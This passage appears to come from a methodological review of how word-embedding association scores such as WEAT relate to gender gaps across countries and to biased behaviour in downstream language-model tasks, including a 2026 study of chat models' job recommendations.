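Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026) also kept the language constant in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, which first appeared at a workshop in 2019 and uses tweets from 2018. They trained a separate set of word2vec vectors on English tweets from each of 99 countries and compared the vectors with 18 statistics on education, politics, work and health.

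Their measure isn't WEAT. They average the vectors of female words and of male words, draw a line from the male average to the female one, and calculate how far a list of other words lies along it:

$$\text{bias}(W)=\operatorname{mean}_{w\in W}\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{f}-\mathbf{m}}{\lVert\mathbf{f}-\mathbf{m}\rVert}$$

where **f** and **m** are the two averages and *W* is a list on one theme, such as government or illness. Positive values mean that the theme leans female.

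Women have more political power in countries where words about government are more strongly associated with women. The bias of these words explains 28% of the variation in an index of political empowerment and 25% of the variation in the share of female ministers. The strongest relationship in the comparison of countries is negative. Women's economic participation is lower where words about community are more strongly associated with women, and the bias of these words explains 33% of the variation. None of the four lists of random words explained more than 9%.

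The political result probably reflects facts more than stereotypes. If a country has many female ministers, people will tweet about them, and "minister" will occur near "she". The vectors are then accurate, much like the English vectors that Caliskan and colleagues found to match the share of women in each occupation.

Several choices make the figures look better than they would on new data. Friedman and colleagues had an algorithm select the most predictive words from each list using a fifth of the countries, then evaluated those words on all the countries, including that fifth. They also tried 162 combinations of word list and statistic. In a parallel analysis of American states, words about threats explained 61% of the gender pay gap with word2vec's skip-gram method, 38% with fastText and 30% with GloVe. They used the skip-gram method for their other experiments because it gave the strongest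 correlations.

The amount of text is another possible confounder. Mauritius had 98,000 tweets, while the largest countries had 10 million each after sampling. The formula doesn't divide by the length of the word vectors, which in word2vec depends on how often a word appears in the training text. Countries with many English tweets could therefore have larger scores for this reason alone, and some of them also have smaller gender gaps. The random lists can't rule this out, because the score of a list with no lean towards either gender stays near zero however long its vectors are.

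The study also provides little evidence about other languages. In Brazil or Thailand, English tweets come from a small, unusual minority that includes tourists and foreign residents.

### From associations to behaviour

A score could match people's attitudes and still fail to predict what a system does. Kurita and colleagues made an early attempt to connect scores with system behaviour, using a pronoun task. A program based on BERT had to decide whether a pronoun in a Wikipedia passage referred to one of two named people or to neither. It gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones. The true shares were 9.8% and 10.3%, so the program was more likely to miss a link between a pronoun and a named person when the pronoun was female.

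Kurita and colleagues then used their log-probability score to measure how male each passage's topic was. The more male the topic, the more likely the program was to fail to link a female pronoun to anyone. They call the two "highly correlated", but the rank correlation is 0.207. The p-value is tiny because there were so many passages. The test also compares passages within one model, so it can't show that a model with a higher bias score makes more such mistakes.

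Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in finished systems in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They deliberately raised and lowered the bias of static embeddings and used them to train hundreds of models. Some models resolved references such as pronouns in English, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. The researchers compared WEAT scores with how differently the systems performed for different groups, and found no reliable correlation that held across tasks and languages. This is a serious problem for translated WEATs, because a debiasing method could lower the score in both languages without making either system fairer.

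Two studies from 2022 raised the same doubt about contextual models. Cao and colleagues compared measures of bias in pretrained models, including CEAT, with measures of bias in downstream tasks. Across 19 models, the two kinds of measure often failed to correlate. Steed and colleagues found that reducing bias in pretrained models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks did little to reduce discrimination by the resulting classifiers. That discrimination depended more on the fine-tuning data.

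### Could the tests be hiding a connection?

One possible explanation for WEAT's failure to predict bias in tasks is that WEAT and the tasks often measure different biases. A test of career and family words, for example, has no obvious bearing on whether a program recognises hate speech against women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took the words for the association test from the task's own data, so that both measured the same bias. It found moderate to high correlations with some task measures but little or none with others. Mismatched words therefore explain only part of the failure. Cao and colleagues also tried to correct for mismatches and noisy data, but found no consistent link between association tests and task measures.

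The other reply is noise. If two measures are unreliable, their correlation will be lower than the correlation between the things they are supposed to measure:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities, meaning how well each measure correlates with a repetition of itself. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.5, roughly the agreement between Lewis and Lupyan's Wikipedia and subtitle scores. The expected observed correlation is then 0.3. With 19 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study of that size would usually fail to detect the correlation.

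If this argument is right, associations may still affect behaviour. But if WEAT is too noisy to correlate with behaviour in a study of 19 models, it is also too noisy for a developer to use to predict which of two models will discriminate less. The disagreement between native speakers' word lists suggests that much of the noise comes from the choice of words. If so, longer or multiple lists would help.

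Measures closer to a model's output may do better. RPAM's scores matched a model's word ratings fairly well, though rating words is very different from judging people.

### Job advertisements in 2026

A recent study of recruitment shows how easily association scores and behaviour can appear to support each other. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 40 job advertisements with the help of a language model. Half used "agentic" words like "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" words like "collaborative" and "supportive". The job titles matched the wording, such as "Senior Sales Strategist" for an agentic advertisement and "Patient Care Coordinator" for a communal one.

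Six small chat models then rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's gender and no other background.

| Advertisement | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 |

The difference between the two kinds of advertisement was significant for women (0.82, calculated from unrounded averages) but not for men (0.26). Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women when the wording is agentic. However, the averages suggest that most of the gender difference comes from the models steering women towards caring and supportive work. Women scored 0.42 above men for communal jobs and only 0.13 below them for agentic jobs.

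Kitahara and Yamaguchi also ran WEAT, with the advertisements as targets and eight male and eight female words as attributes. The agentic advertisements were closer to the male words in every case, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. They say this corroborates the behavioural results, but acknowledge that the evidence is indirect because the vectors came from two embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, while the ratings came from six different chat models.

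A follow-up experiment in the same study weakens the connection further. It showed the chat models only the job title or only the description. With descriptions alone, women's recommendation scores still differed by 0.69 between the two kinds of job. With titles alone, there was no significant difference for either gender. Yet the titles had the stronger measured association in Gemma-embedding, with an effect size of 1.42 compared with 1.01 for the descriptions. In Qwen3-embedding, the titles had an effect size of 1.45.

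The results for the chat models from the same two families don't match the scores either. Analysed separately, Gemma 3 had a significant effect for women and Qwen 3 did not. There were only 20 advertisements of each kind per model, so this could be due to chance.

The effect on women also disappeared when the models played the job seeker instead of the recruiter. As female job seekers, they rated their interest at 8.35 for agentic jobs and 8.47 for communal ones, which was not a significant difference. The advertisements, and therefore their WEAT scores, were the same in both roles. A measure of association that ignores the task could not have predicted both results, however accurate it was.
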